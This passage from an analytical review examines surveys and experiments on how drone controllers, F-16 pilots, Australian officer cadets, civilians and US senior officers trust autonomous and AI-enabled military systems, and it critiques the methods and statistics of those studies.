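Respondents' other complaint was that drone crews were not in danger themselves, which better cameras would not change. They wanted pilots with "skin in the game". Some pictured drone crews as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops below. Controllers described the comfort of having a crewed aircraft overhead as a "warm fuzzy" feeling. Most knew that a person was flying the drone, and some knew the pilots personally, so ignorance of how drones work does not explain their preference.

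Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for one. A controller might be sure that a Reaper can hit the right house but still want a crewed jet when his own platoon is next door. The researchers found no level of confidence at which trust followed, and they suggest that confidence in drones may not yet have been high enough.

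### What controllers did in later battles

Drone crews and others who had worked with them disputed the findings. Colby Howard had directed both crewed and uncrewed aircraft as a controller in Iraq. He and Jon Askonas argued that most respondents had little experience with armed drones, and compared the A-10 question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would prefer one horse or ten horseless carriages. They also pointed out that remote crews can ignore danger to their aircraft and stay to help, while a pilot in the cockpit may have to leave. By their count, drones had caused only one documented friendly-fire incident involving American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft, though many more crewed aircraft were flying.

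These facts count against the controllers' judgment but do not show that Macdonald and Schneider misreported it. The researchers replied that they were studying what drives the preference and took no position on whether it was correct.

Anderson and colleagues, who included senior Predator and Reaper pilots, made a stronger case from the combat record. In the battle against Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger-close", meaning near enough to put friendly troops at significant risk of injury, and some landed within 25 metres of them. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40 per cent of the coalition's strikes. Almost 90 per cent of respondents had said they preferred a crewed aircraft in such conditions.

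The combat record shows that troops relied on drones in such conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that troops will not trust them, especially if trust means willingness to use them. The record is weaker evidence of what controllers preferred. A controller whose unit is under fire uses what is available, and the drones' small missiles were often safer near friendly troops than the bombs that jets carried. Anderson and colleagues say that crewed aircraft were available too, and that controllers matched the weapon to the job. That may be true, but it does not establish which aircraft controllers would have wanted if both had carried the same missile. Much of this fighting also took place after the survey closed, so some controllers may have changed their minds.

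Their criticism of the sample is harder to answer. Snowball sampling tends to recruit friends who think alike, and this sample included observers who could not control strikes. About half of all Marine controllers were also aircrew from crewed aircraft, who might favour crewed aircraft. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that controllers may have had good reason to be wary at the time, because Air Force Predator crews had received less than 4 per cent of the training time per flight hour that fighter crews had. If so, some of the apparent dislike of distance may have been a fair judgment of inexperienced crews.

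### Experience with drones had a weaker effect

Macdonald and Schneider tested whether controllers with more experience of drones liked them more, as would be expected if unfamiliarity explained the preference. Neither serving in Iraq or Afghanistan nor controlling an armed drone in combat made a statistically significant difference. On average, drones accounted for only 20 per cent of the aircraft that respondents had directed. Those with a higher share were slightly more favourable to drones, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 31 per cent of the time even if experience had no effect.

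Personal contact looked more promising. Controllers had met the crew of a crewed aircraft beforehand 12 per cent of the time and spoken to them by phone 30 per cent of the time. For drone crews, the figures were 6 and 13 per cent. The shares who preferred drones or had no preference were twice as high among controllers with more than average contact with drone crews. This result also fell short of significance, with about an 11 per cent probability of arising by chance. Macdonald and Schneider read these results as a hint that preferences can change, which is reasonable, although significance tests are unreliable with a sample like theirs.

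The contrast with the F-16 pilots probably has several causes. Lyons compared pilots' opinions over three years, while Macdonald and Schneider compared more and less experienced people at a single time, which makes change harder to detect. The F-16 pilots also had much clearer evidence that their system worked. A pilot watching the student's video knows what would have happened without Auto-GCAS, but a controller who gets good support from a drone does not learn whether a jet would have done better. Finally, combat experience with drones cannot remove the objection that their crews are safe, because that is true however good their support is.

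### What a life-saving override can tell us about weapons

One objection to using the F-16 research here is that Auto-GCAS is not a weapon. Its mistakes usually spoil a manoeuvre, whereas an autonomous weapon's mistake may kill someone who never accepted the risk. Auto-GCAS also has an easier task. It uses a map to locate the ground, which does not move, whereas a weapon may have to identify fighters among people who can move, hide or surrender. A pilot can consistently be glad that software pulled him out of a dive and believe that software should never decide to kill. Verdiesen's respondents seem to have partly shared that objection.

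Trust in a weapon would also be harder to earn this way. After a save, the pilot is alive and there is a recording that anyone in the squadron can understand. After a strike, it may take weeks to learn whether the dead were the intended targets, and sometimes nobody finds out. Soldiers could watch 20 videos of apparently successful strikes and learn very little about how often the weapon hit the wrong target, yet their trust might rise as fast as the pilots' did, with much less reason.

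For these reasons, the F-16 pilots' approval can't be treated as approval of autonomous weapons. The research is more useful for understanding how people's opinions of a machine with real authority change once they have experience with it. Lyons noted in 2017 that Air Force research lacked data on this. A survey of F-16 pilots in 2010 would probably have found considerable hostility to Auto-GCAS, and would have predicted their 2017 views poorly. Surveys about imagined weapons could be just as unreliable, either understating or overstating later support. A weapon that kept misidentifying targets, for example, would presumably lose whatever support it had at first.

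The pilots' reasons for accepting Auto-GCAS's override also apply better to some weapons than to others. They apply fairly well to a ship's automatic gun, which protects a crew who would probably die if it waited for them to act, but poorly to a drone that searches a town for people to attack.

In the field study, the Air Force researchers also sought pilots' opinions of a future system, an "autonomous wingman", which is an uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside them. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) discusses the trust that people would need in military robots, which might someday have authority to make lethal decisions. But it is unclear whether trust in one machine carries over to another. In a later simulator study, 13 fighter pilots monitored several uncrewed aircraft, one of them unreliable, and chose one for a strike. Lyons told PsyPost,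 in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, that the team found no evidence that a bad experience with one aircraft had lowered pilots' opinion of the others, though he wanted to see the result replicated. If good experiences don't carry over either, years of flying with Auto-GCAS would do little to make pilots trust an armed wingman. They would have to fly with the wingman itself, which is also the US Navy's view, according to TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*.

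## Australian cadets asked whether they would deploy with robots

Junior officers will probably lead the first combat units that contain armed robots. In early 2019, researchers from the University of New South Wales surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra, which serves the army, navy and air force. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) said they believed it was the largest survey of serving military personnel on autonomous military technology at the time. The trainees had only short descriptions to judge from, whereas the F-16 pilots had rated a system in their own aircraft.

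Army officer cadets made up 45 per cent of the sample, air force officer cadets 33 per cent and navy midshipmen 22 per cent; "cadets" here covers all three. Nearly all were between 18 and 24. Women made up 26.8 per cent, fairly close to the 21.5 per cent that *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2021) reports for the Australian forces' junior officers.

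The Australian government and the US Air Force's research office helped pay for the research. A greater worry is that the cadets may have known which answer their service preferred. According to Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, the Australian military had an "unwritten policy" against completely autonomous weapons. A cadet who rejected the most independent robot could have been giving a personal opinion or repeating what they had been taught.

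### Four robots, each more independent

The researchers asked the cadets how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". They described four "potentially lethal" robots, which the table lists under short labels.

| Robot | What it can do | Willing or somewhat willing | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | Nothing by itself; a human operator controls every function | About 94% | 3.3% |
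| Partly automated | Performs some preprogrammed functions by itself, under human control | About 87% | 6.0% |
| Area-limited | Uses preprogrammed "decision making" to choose how to apply force "in predefined areas without the need for direct human oversight" | 51.7% | 25–32% |
| Self-directing | Imitates human-level decisions, sets and completes its own tasks anywhere with no human input, and learns from its mistakes | 13.2% fully willing; no total given | About 47% |

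Some of these figures are calculated from numbers that Galliott and Wyatt report. For the two robots under human control, they give the numbers of cadets who refused or were uncertain, which imply about 812 respondents in all. The figure for the area-limited robot is a range because they write that uncertainty "rose 16.6 percent from 6.8 percent", which could mean that it rose to 16.6 per cent or by 16.6 percentage points.

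Support fell by about 35 percentage points between the partly automated robot and the area-limited one, the step at which a human stops controlling the use of force. Only 15.8 per cent of cadets were fully willing to deploy with the area-limited robot, and another 36 per cent were somewhat willing.

Galliott and Wyatt treat the area-limited robot as roughly equivalent to a semi-autonomous weapon. But a robot that decides how to use force without direct oversight may well meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon. It is unclear from the description whether the robot picks its own targets. If cadets assumed it did, a slim majority accepted an autonomous weapon as long as someone had limited where it could operate. This would fit the view of campaigners such as Article 36 that control over where a system operates is an important part of human control.

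The self-directing robot goes well beyond what the American definition requires. It chooses its own missions, works in any environment and changes its behaviour as it learns. A cadet might refuse to serve with it for any of these reasons but have no objection to a machine that selects targets within a mission set by a commander. The survey can't separate these objections because it introduces all three features at once.

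The list also omits a human on the loop, a common arrangement in which a supervisor watches the robot use force and can stop it. The survey therefore doesn't clearly measure support for this arrangement. The Georgia Tech survey omitted it too.

Twenty-seven cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with even the remote-controlled robot, and 24 were uncertain, although Australian forces already use remotely operated gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt think that the idea of a lethal robot put some cadets off, regardless of what the machine could do, and they recommend training to "dispel remaining myths". The 27 responses are weak evidence for this explanation. The researchers did not ask about a team without robots, so some of the 27 may have been reluctant to deploy to combat at all. A few may also have ticked the wrong box.

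### Did most cadets refuse the self-directing robot?

Galliott and Wyatt write that the self-directing robot was the only one that a majority of cadets would not deploy with. In their conclusion, they call this "a significant majority". The Canberra Times article *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* repeated the claim, reporting that "most" trainee officers were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.

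The results for the separate services do not support this. The shares who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling were 41.9 per cent in the navy, 48.2 per cent in the army and 50 per cent in the air force. Weighting each by the service's share of the sample gives the overall figure:

(0.22 × 41.9) + (0.45 × 48.2) + (0.33 × 50) = 9.2 + 21.7 + 16.5 = 47.4 per cent

Small errors in the weights would not make the claim true. No service was above 50 per cent, so no weighted average of the three could exceed 50 per cent.

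Galliott and Wyatt chart the answers for all four robots, but they do not quote the percentage of cadets who totally refused to deploy with the self-directing one. They report that 13.2 per cent were fully willing. If 47.4 per cent refused, about 39 per cent were somewhat willing or uncertain.

The claim could be true if the service figures counted only cadets who were "unwilling", and Galliott and Wyatt added "or somewhat unwilling" by mistake. However, they also say that army cadets were the most opposed to all four robots, whereas counting only the "unwilling" would make air force cadets more opposed to the self-directing robot. The simplest reading is that the service figures include the "somewhat unwilling", as Galliott and Wyatt say, and that slightly less than half of the cadets refused.

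Very probably, fewer than half of the cadets said they were willing to deploy with the self-directing robot. This would be false only if almost none were uncertain, and many had been uncertain about the area-limited robot. But it is misleading to count uncertainty as refusal, because a demonstration or a good explanation might persuade an uncertain cadet, as it did many F-16 pilots.

*Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, by Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, draws on the same survey and concludes that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions", whereas Galliott and Wyatt say they have challenged the assumption that junior leaders are inherently open to them. The two publications differ mostly in emphasis. About nine in ten cadets would work with a robot that a human controls, and about half would work with one that uses force on its own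 within set limits.

### What the cadets hoped for and what worried them

The cadets also rated how much 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks of autonomous systems influenced their willingness to deploy. For some of these, the table shows the share of cadets who called each one important.

| Possible benefit or risk | Called it important |
|---|---|
| **Benefits** | |
| Less harm to Australian personnel, allies and civilians (three separate items) | 83–89% |
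| New jobs and skills | 33.6% |
| Lower costs | 26.5% |
| Less harm to enemy combatants | Under 12% |
| **Risks** | |
| Inaccurate targeting and identification | Over 86% |
| Lack of safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Unclear accountability | 59.4% |
| Weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Weaker unit cohesion | 45.4% |

The cadets cared much more about who would get hurt than about saving money. *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021) reports that they gave almost the same weight to protecting civilians as to protecting service personnel. Galliott and Wyatt had expected the cadets to value lower costs, because defence planners often give savings as a reason to buy robots.

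Few cadets saw sparing enemy combatants as an important benefit. Galliott and Wyatt call this "a warning sign" and recommend more ethics training. Their concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants who are still fighting, and a cadet can respect those laws without seeing fewer enemy casualties as a reason to work with a robot. Indifference to wounded or surrendering enemies, whom the law protects, would be more troubling. The question did not distinguish them from enemies who are still fighting, even though recognising surrender is one of the hardest tasks an autonomous weapon might face.

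Cadets were more concerned about losing control of the robot than about who would answer for its mistakes. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that cadets worried more about robots going "rogue", while officers already have to think about accountability. Cadets may instead have assumed that the commander would be responsible, as commanders usually are, and seen little left to decide. Still, more than a quarter called accountability somewhat important.

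The cadets were less concerned about effects on the forces themselves. More of them rated the risk to service values as unimportant than said so of any other risk, and about 13 per cent were unsure how to rate it or the risk of psychological harm. Galliott and Wyatt find this worrying because of research on psychological injury among drone crews. One might also expect it from people of about 20 who have not yet served in a war.

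Later accounts simplified these results. The researchers had asked all the cadets, including those willing to deploy with robots, to rate a list of risks, and slightly more cadets rated inaccurate targeting as important than rated safety as important. The Canberra Times wrote that safety was the main reason for refusing, given by 80 per cent of the trainees.

### What would make them trust a robot

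In a separate article from 2021, Galliott and Wyatt used the survey to examine how a robot's design might affect officers' trust. They gave cadets five general factors to consider: how well they could understand the system, how easy it was to use, how they felt while using it, how well it served their purpose and how well it suited the operation. They also listed five features that a robot might have:

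- a way to find out who had authorised its actions
- a description of what it planned to do
- a way to determine how much risk it would take in targeting decisions
- confirmation that it had understood a command
- a display of how confident it was in its decisions

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that trust would depend less on ease of use than on whether the robot made decisions reliably and openly, and whether officers could meaningfully monitor it. Officers could monitor a robot better if it confirmed commands and displayed its confidence in what it had identified. If an officer told a robot to watch a bridge, confirmation would let the officer check, before the robot left, that it had not interpreted "watch" as "attack anyone on". The confidence display would let the officer step in when the robot's confidence was low.

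These features would help only if they were accurate. Suppose a robot displays 90 per cent confidence whenever it identifies an armed man but is right only 60 per cent of the time. An officer who believed the display would trust the robot more than an officer without the display, and so would make more mistakes. The cadets had no robot whose reports they could check, so they could not take this into account.

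The F-16 pilots' answers are a reason to be cautious about asking people in advance what they will trust. The pilots praised Auto-GCAS's chevrons, which resemble the description of planned actions on the cadets' list, but their trust was much more closely tied to how well they thought the system performed. Cadets might likewise want explanations most before they have seen the robot work.

The cadets' trust could also affect whether others rely on the robots. Galliott and Wyatt argue that if a lieutenant does not want an armed robot in the platoon, the soldiers are unlikely to trust it either, and will ignore it or leave it behind regardless of official doctrine. This is plausible, but the survey did not include sergeants, who advise lieutenants and often have more influence over how a platoon uses its equipment. Galliott and Wyatt recommend surveying them next.

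### Differences between the services

Navy cadets were the least likely to refuse the self-directing robot, at 41.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of air force cadets. They were also more often uncertain about the two most independent robots, so part of the gap comes from cadets who were undecided rather than willing. A gap this large would arise by chance in about 9 per cent of random samples of these sizes.

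The services differed most clearly over the area-limited robot. Fourteen per cent of army cadets flatly refused to deploy with it, compared with 9.3 per cent in the air force and 7.8 per cent in the navy. By the same calculation, the gap between the army and the navy would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Army cadets were also more likely to call accuracy and safety important, and twice as likely as air force cadets to call sparing enemy combatants unimportant.

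Galliott and Wyatt doubt that service culture fully explains these differences, because the cadets had done most of their training together. The cadets may have pictured different machines. An army cadet probably pictures a robot in a combat team as an armed vehicle moving among soldiers and perhaps civilians. A navy cadet may think of an automatic gun that protects a ship's crew and rarely has a civilian in front of it. People with different attitudes may also choose different services. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, and Galliott and Wyatt suggest asking each service about the systems it plans to buy.

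### Are soldiers more willing than civilians?

Galliott and Wyatt wanted to test the common assumption that military personnel support autonomous weapons more than civilians do. They surveyed only cadets, so any comparison with civilians has to rely on other researchers' polls that used different questions.

The earlier polls that Galliott and Wyatt cite show how much the wording of the question affects the answers. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, more than half of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, though Galliott and Wyatt criticise its "highly emotive" wording. In a 2015 online poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, 67 per cent supported a ban. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, found in a 2016 study that 48 per cent of Americans were opposed at first, but only 27 per cent were opposed when he described the weapons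 as protecting American soldiers and working better than remote-controlled ones.

The closest match to the cadet survey is an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in January 2019. Of the 1,000 Australians polled, 59 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 16 per cent supported them and 25 per cent were unsure. The cadets seem less opposed, though the gap depends on the robot. About 47 per cent were unwilling to deploy with the self-directing robot, 12 points below the opposition in the Ipsos poll. At most 32 per cent were unwilling to deploy with the area-limited robot.

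Neither comparison is exact. The poll was about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, a broader category than the area-limited robot and a less extreme one than the self-directing robot. Civilians also judged whether anyone should use such weapons, while cadets said whether they would serve beside one. Cadets might approve of a weapon but not want to be near it, or disapprove of it but expect to go wherever the service sends them. The cadets were also younger than the general public and mostly men, so some of the gap may reflect age and sex rather than being in the military.

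The best measure of current civilian opinion is a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, not including Australia, which Ipsos carried out between 28 January and 2 March 2026. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the results. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The most autonomous was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The table shows average scores for that system and for using AI to identify targets for air strikes, along with average agreement that machines must never decide over life and death without human control.

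| Country | AI identifies air-strike targets | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines must never decide over life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
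| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, so civilians, like the cadets, were most reluctant when a machine used lethal force by itself. But its average score was below the middle of the scale (4) only in the United Kingdom. The same civilians agreed strongly that machines must never make such decisions alone, which the defence system appears to do. Many of them seem not to apply this principle fully to a particular case, at least when the machine is defending their side and its targets are "enemy units". A cadet's agreement with a principle may therefore not predict what the cadet would accept in practice.

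The averages probably overstate acceptance somewhat, because people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no rating at all. Respondents could answer that they were unable to assess a use, and 28.5 per cent in France did so for all six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China.

The earlier poll asked about autonomous weapons in general and the later one about a defensive system, so comparing them doesn't show that the public has warmed to autonomous weapons since 2019. Jungherr and colleagues expect objections of principle to count for more with an offensive system. The 2026 scores also can't show whether the Australian cadets were unusual, because willingness to deploy can't be converted into a rating of appropriateness.

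The 2026 survey is more useful for explaining why soldiers and civilians might differ. People who saw AI as beneficial to society were much more supportive of its military uses, and so were people with more hawkish views. If soldiers are more hawkish than average, they may accept autonomous weapons more readily for that reason alone. This would fit the Georgia Tech results, in which the military group was more accepting of killing by both robots and human soldiers.

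Soldiers and civilians may also share some worries. In a 2026 experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected civilians' support for autonomous weapons, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Inaccurate targeting was also the risk that most cadets called important.

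Researchers have occasionally asked military personnel and civilians the same questions, with mixed results. The military group was more accepting in the Georgia Tech survey, but Verdiesen's defence staff trusted the autonomous drone less than civilians did, and none of these samples was representative. Kahn and colleagues also compared West Point cadets with civilians, but on how they handled an algorithm's advice. It is plausible that Australian soldiers are more willing than civilians, since cadets refused less often than civilians objected, but this is unproven because the two groups were not asked about the same machine.

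## American senior officers and cadets rate imagined AI systems

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel, asked officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island to rate invented AI systems, each with a random combination of features. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let him separate the effects of individual features, whereas the Australian survey could not show which features of the most independent robot the cadets objected to. He published the full results in January 2026.

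These officers were far more experienced than the Australian cadets. Most were between 36 and 55, and many had served for decades. The US military draws its generals and admirals from this group. Lushenko thought they might distrust AI, partly because military organisations tend to be wary of technology that threatens their established missions.

Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's earlier commentary for the Modern War Institute on the same experiment. Each officer rated nine systems, producing more than 800 ratings. That is enough to detect fairly small effects among these officers, but the ratings still come from fewer than 100 people. Lushenko calls them representative of the senior officers at the two colleges, but also a convenience sample, meaning people he could easily reach. Officers with a particular interest in AI may have been more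 likely to take part.

### What the officers read

Lushenko asked the officers to imagine the US Army using a "new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. They then read a list of nine features describing the circumstances of its use and the results. A computer chose the value of each feature at random.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space |
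| Purpose | Strikes, or a non-lethal task such as intelligence collection, communication relay or protection |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum |
| Control | Manual, mixed-initiative or fully autonomous |
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 up to, apparently, the thousands |
| US soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high |
| Regulation | None, American or international |
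| Another country using it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia |

With mixed-initiative control, the human and the machine share control of the task. After reading each list, the officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

Random choice sometimes produced strange systems, such as a communication relay that killed civilians. Lushenko accepts this but argues that military planners also have to work with uncertain and incomplete information. This is not a very good defence, because a planner who lacks information can wait for more or make a cautious guess, whereas an officer who reads about such a relay has to ignore part of the description or invent an explanation for it.

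The officers seem to have answered consistently. Lushenko showed them one scenario both before and after the nine ratings, and their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. He also checked whether they were paying attention, partly by checking that they took at least one minute. That minimum seems lenient, because they had 81 details to read, nine for each of the nine systems.

### From one rating to an average effect

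Suppose an officer reads about a fully autonomous aircraft that carries out strikes. It has maximum precision, kills 20–22 civilians, saves 200–220 soldiers and contributes highly to the mission. It operates under international regulation, and China has the same technology. The officer gives it a 4. Lushenko converted ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, which means subtracting 1 and dividing by 4:

(4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75

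The effect of autonomy has to be estimated from all the ratings together, because a single rating reflects every feature of the system. This officer may dislike the aircraft's autonomy but be impressed by the number of soldiers it saves. About a third of the 800 or so descriptions were of fully autonomous systems and another third were of systems with mixed-initiative control. Because the computer chose the other features at random, both groups had roughly the same mix of platforms, purposes and death tolls. The fully autonomous systems scored 0.59 on average and the mixed-initiative ones 0.68, so the average effect of moving from mixed-initiative control to full autonomy was −0.09, or about a third of a point on the original five-point scale.

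Statisticians call this an average marginal component effect. Lushenko estimated the effects of all nine features together in a regression, which gives nearly the same answer as subtracting the averages.

He misleadingly describes each effect as a change in the probability that officers trust a system. A fall of 0.09 could mean that about a third of officers lowered their rating by one point, or that fewer lowered it by several points, so it doesn't mean that nine in every hundred stopped trusting the system.

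### What raised and lowered trust

The table shows the main results. Each effect is a comparison with one particular value of the same feature.

| Change | Average trust after the change | Effect (0–1 scale) | Effect (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of mixed-initiative control | 0.59 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | 0.70 | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | 0.68 | +0.07 | +0.28 |
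| Protection instead of strikes | 0.66 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | 0.47 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | 0.67 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| International regulation instead of none | 0.67 | +0.09 | +0.36 |

Most of these averages are above the middle of the scale, although Lushenko stresses the officers' scepticism. Even the fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, or about 3.4 out of 5. Only the systems that killed the most civilians scored below 0.5. The officers seem to have been mildly trusting overall, with clear preferences about which systems they would trust more.

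The gap between mixed-initiative control and full autonomy is about as large as the 11-point gap in trust (out of 100) that Verdiesen found among Dutch defence staff. The similarity may be a coincidence because the two studies used different scales and scenarios, but both groups trusted machines less without human control.

Officers trusted manually operated systems significantly less than mixed-initiative ones, though more than fully autonomous ones. Judging from the other averages, manual operation scored about 0.64. In the Georgia Tech and Australian surveys, by contrast, people accepted robots most readily when a human controlled them completely. The results may differ partly because those researchers asked what was acceptable or whom cadets would serve with, while Lushenko asked about trust in a technology. Officers may see little point in an AI system that a person has to operate by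 hand, or may doubt that the person could keep up.

Officers objected to full autonomy somewhat more when the system carried out strikes. Lushenko reports an effect of −0.12 in that case, which probably compares fully autonomous strike systems with mixed-initiative ones. If it is instead an extra penalty on top of the general one for full autonomy, the total loss would be considerably larger. Among mixed-initiative systems, those for intelligence, communications or protection scored 0.10 or 0.11 higher than those for strikes. One officer wrote that they trusted AI more for operations such as humanitarian relief.

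### Human control as one consideration among several

The effects can be added to estimate how officers would react to several changes at once. Take an aircraft that carries out strikes with moderate precision, mixed-initiative control and no regulation. Now make it fully autonomous, but also give it maximum precision and put it under international regulation:

−0.09 + 0.11 + 0.09 = +0.11

On these figures, officers would trust the autonomous aircraft more than the original one. They would still trust it more, by 0.08, with the larger penalty of 0.12 for autonomous strikes. The sum is valid only if the effects do not depend on one another, which may not be quite true, but it suggests that many officers would consider trading human control for other benefits. Asking them only whether they wanted a human in control would probably not have revealed this.

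The officers' written comments suggest that they disagreed about such trade-offs. One wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", which implies that high enough accuracy might make up for the missing human. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." A third thought that AI should never make the final decision to proceed. An average of −0.09 could come from many officers who mildly prefer human control or from a few who reject full autonomy. Better engineering might persuade the first group to accept such a system, but not the second.

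The size of an effect also depends on the values that the researcher compares, so we can't conclude that officers cared more than three times as much about civilian deaths as about autonomy. Lushenko compared a number of civilian deaths close to zero with a very large one. If the highest number had been 20, the effect would presumably have been smaller.

### Trust in a system that has already killed

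Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Systems that killed the most civilians scored 0.47, which implies a score of about 0.78 for those that killed at most two. When a system killed more than about 20 civilians, officers trusted it less no matter how much it contributed to the mission. Saving soldiers raised trust, but officers gave it less weight than civilian deaths.

These ratings may not measure trust in Lushenko's sense, which is the expectation that a technology will perform reliably. The officers had already read how the system performed. An officer who reads that it killed 1,000 civilians may be quite sure that it would do so again, and rate it low out of disapproval. Answers about civilian deaths may therefore be closer to moral judgments than to predictions. The same problem affects the ratings for contribution to the mission, though probably less strongly.

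Lushenko argues that officers accept that soldiers should bear more of the risk in war than civilians, and that this contradicts theorists who think remote weapons have eroded moral limits on killing. Some comments show officers taking civilian deaths seriously. One distrusted any system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save no more than two soldiers. But the same officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved "at least as many US soldiers", a standard that counts civilian and military deaths equally and does not require soldiers to bear more risk.

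He also infers that officers expect to lose at least 20–22 soldiers in a war. The officers had read how many soldiers each system saved, but not how many died. An officer who gives little credit for saving two soldiers may still be unwilling to lose 20.

### Regulation and other countries

Systems under international rules scored 0.67 and those under American rules 0.66, a difference that was not statistically significant, although Lushenko emphasises international regulation. Unregulated systems scored about 0.58, estimated from the size of the effect. The officers seem mostly to have wanted some kind of oversight. One trusted American oversight but also wanted international oversight to ensure that the United States complied with international law.

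Officers who favoured requiring Congress to approve military AI also gave ratings 0.14 higher. Lushenko takes this to suggest that congressional approval would increase trust. However, he did not vary congressional approval in the descriptions, so he was comparing officers who held different opinions and may have differed in other ways too. The result was also significant only by his relatively loose standard, which accepts a 10 per cent probability of a chance result.

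The platform made no clear difference to officers' trust. Lushenko had expected them to trust ground systems most, because ground combat is so vivid to the people who make decisions about it. Officers also trusted a system about equally whichever country had it, although nearly all of them identified China and Russia as adversaries. Lushenko had expected more trust in systems that adversaries were using, because officers would fear falling behind. In their comments, a few instead saw an adversary's use of a system as a reason to trust it less. One pointed out that if China had adopted a technology, it might also have developed ways to counter it.

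### Did they rate an adviser or a weapon?

Lushenko's 2026 article is about trust in AI "used for strategic-level decision-making", where leaders debate whether to use force abroad. But the scenario the officers read describes an army that adopts a new technology in a war that has already begun. It specifies the technology's platform, its task, such as carrying out strikes, and a death toll. The technology never recommends a strategy or advises anyone on whether to fight.

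In the earlier commentary for the Modern War Institute, which began with autonomous weapons in Gaza, Libya and Ukraine, Lushenko described the same ratings as evidence of officers' willingness to work with AI "on the battlefield". That description better matches what the officers read.

Lushenko anticipates this objection and argues that attitudes probably carry over between tactics, campaign planning and strategy, because senior officers are responsible for connecting all three and may judge AI by the same criteria in each. He adds that senior British officers seem to weigh similar factors at every level. Some of the features in his study might matter at every level. A general who wants accurate weapons presumably also wants accurate advice, and one who wants a human to share control of a drone may also want a human to decide whether to go to war.

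But the importance of each feature could change a great deal. Suppose software advises a president that an enemy will back down if the United States moves an aircraft carrier closer. The software has no platform, and its precision is hard to define because the situation may never recur. The worst error would be advice that leads to a war nobody wanted. An officer could reasonably trust AI to intercept missiles but not trust it at all on this question, or accept it as one adviser among many but never let it control a missile.

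Lushenko's own work gives reasons to doubt that attitudes toward battlefield AI carry over easily to AI used for strategy. His article cites research showing that service members distinguish between the two. In his second experiment, also from October 2023, officers gave different answers about AI for battlefield and strategic decisions. The conjoint experiment is therefore good evidence of what made these officers trust a new military technology, but weak evidence of how much they would trust an AI adviser on strategy.

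Lushenko suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the experiment with scenarios about deterring or ending a war, which would settle much of the question. An exercise he ran at the Army War College came closer to the subject, because students had to decide what to do with strategic advice that an AI had actually given them. In the college's podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss how he divided a class into three groups. One planned without AI, one used it to check for anything they had missed, and one used it from the start to write a policy. After comparing their experiences, the students concluded that people need expertise of their own to recognise AI's bad answers. Lushenko gave no measurements.

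He also acknowledges that officers answered only once, so the results cannot show how trust changes as people gain experience or as AI improves, and that they answered without the fear and lack of sleep that affect decisions in a crisis. The officers answered in October 2023, when few officers had worked with the kind of AI that American forces have since used in the war against Iran. Officers now at the war colleges might answer differently.

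### Centaurs and minotaurs

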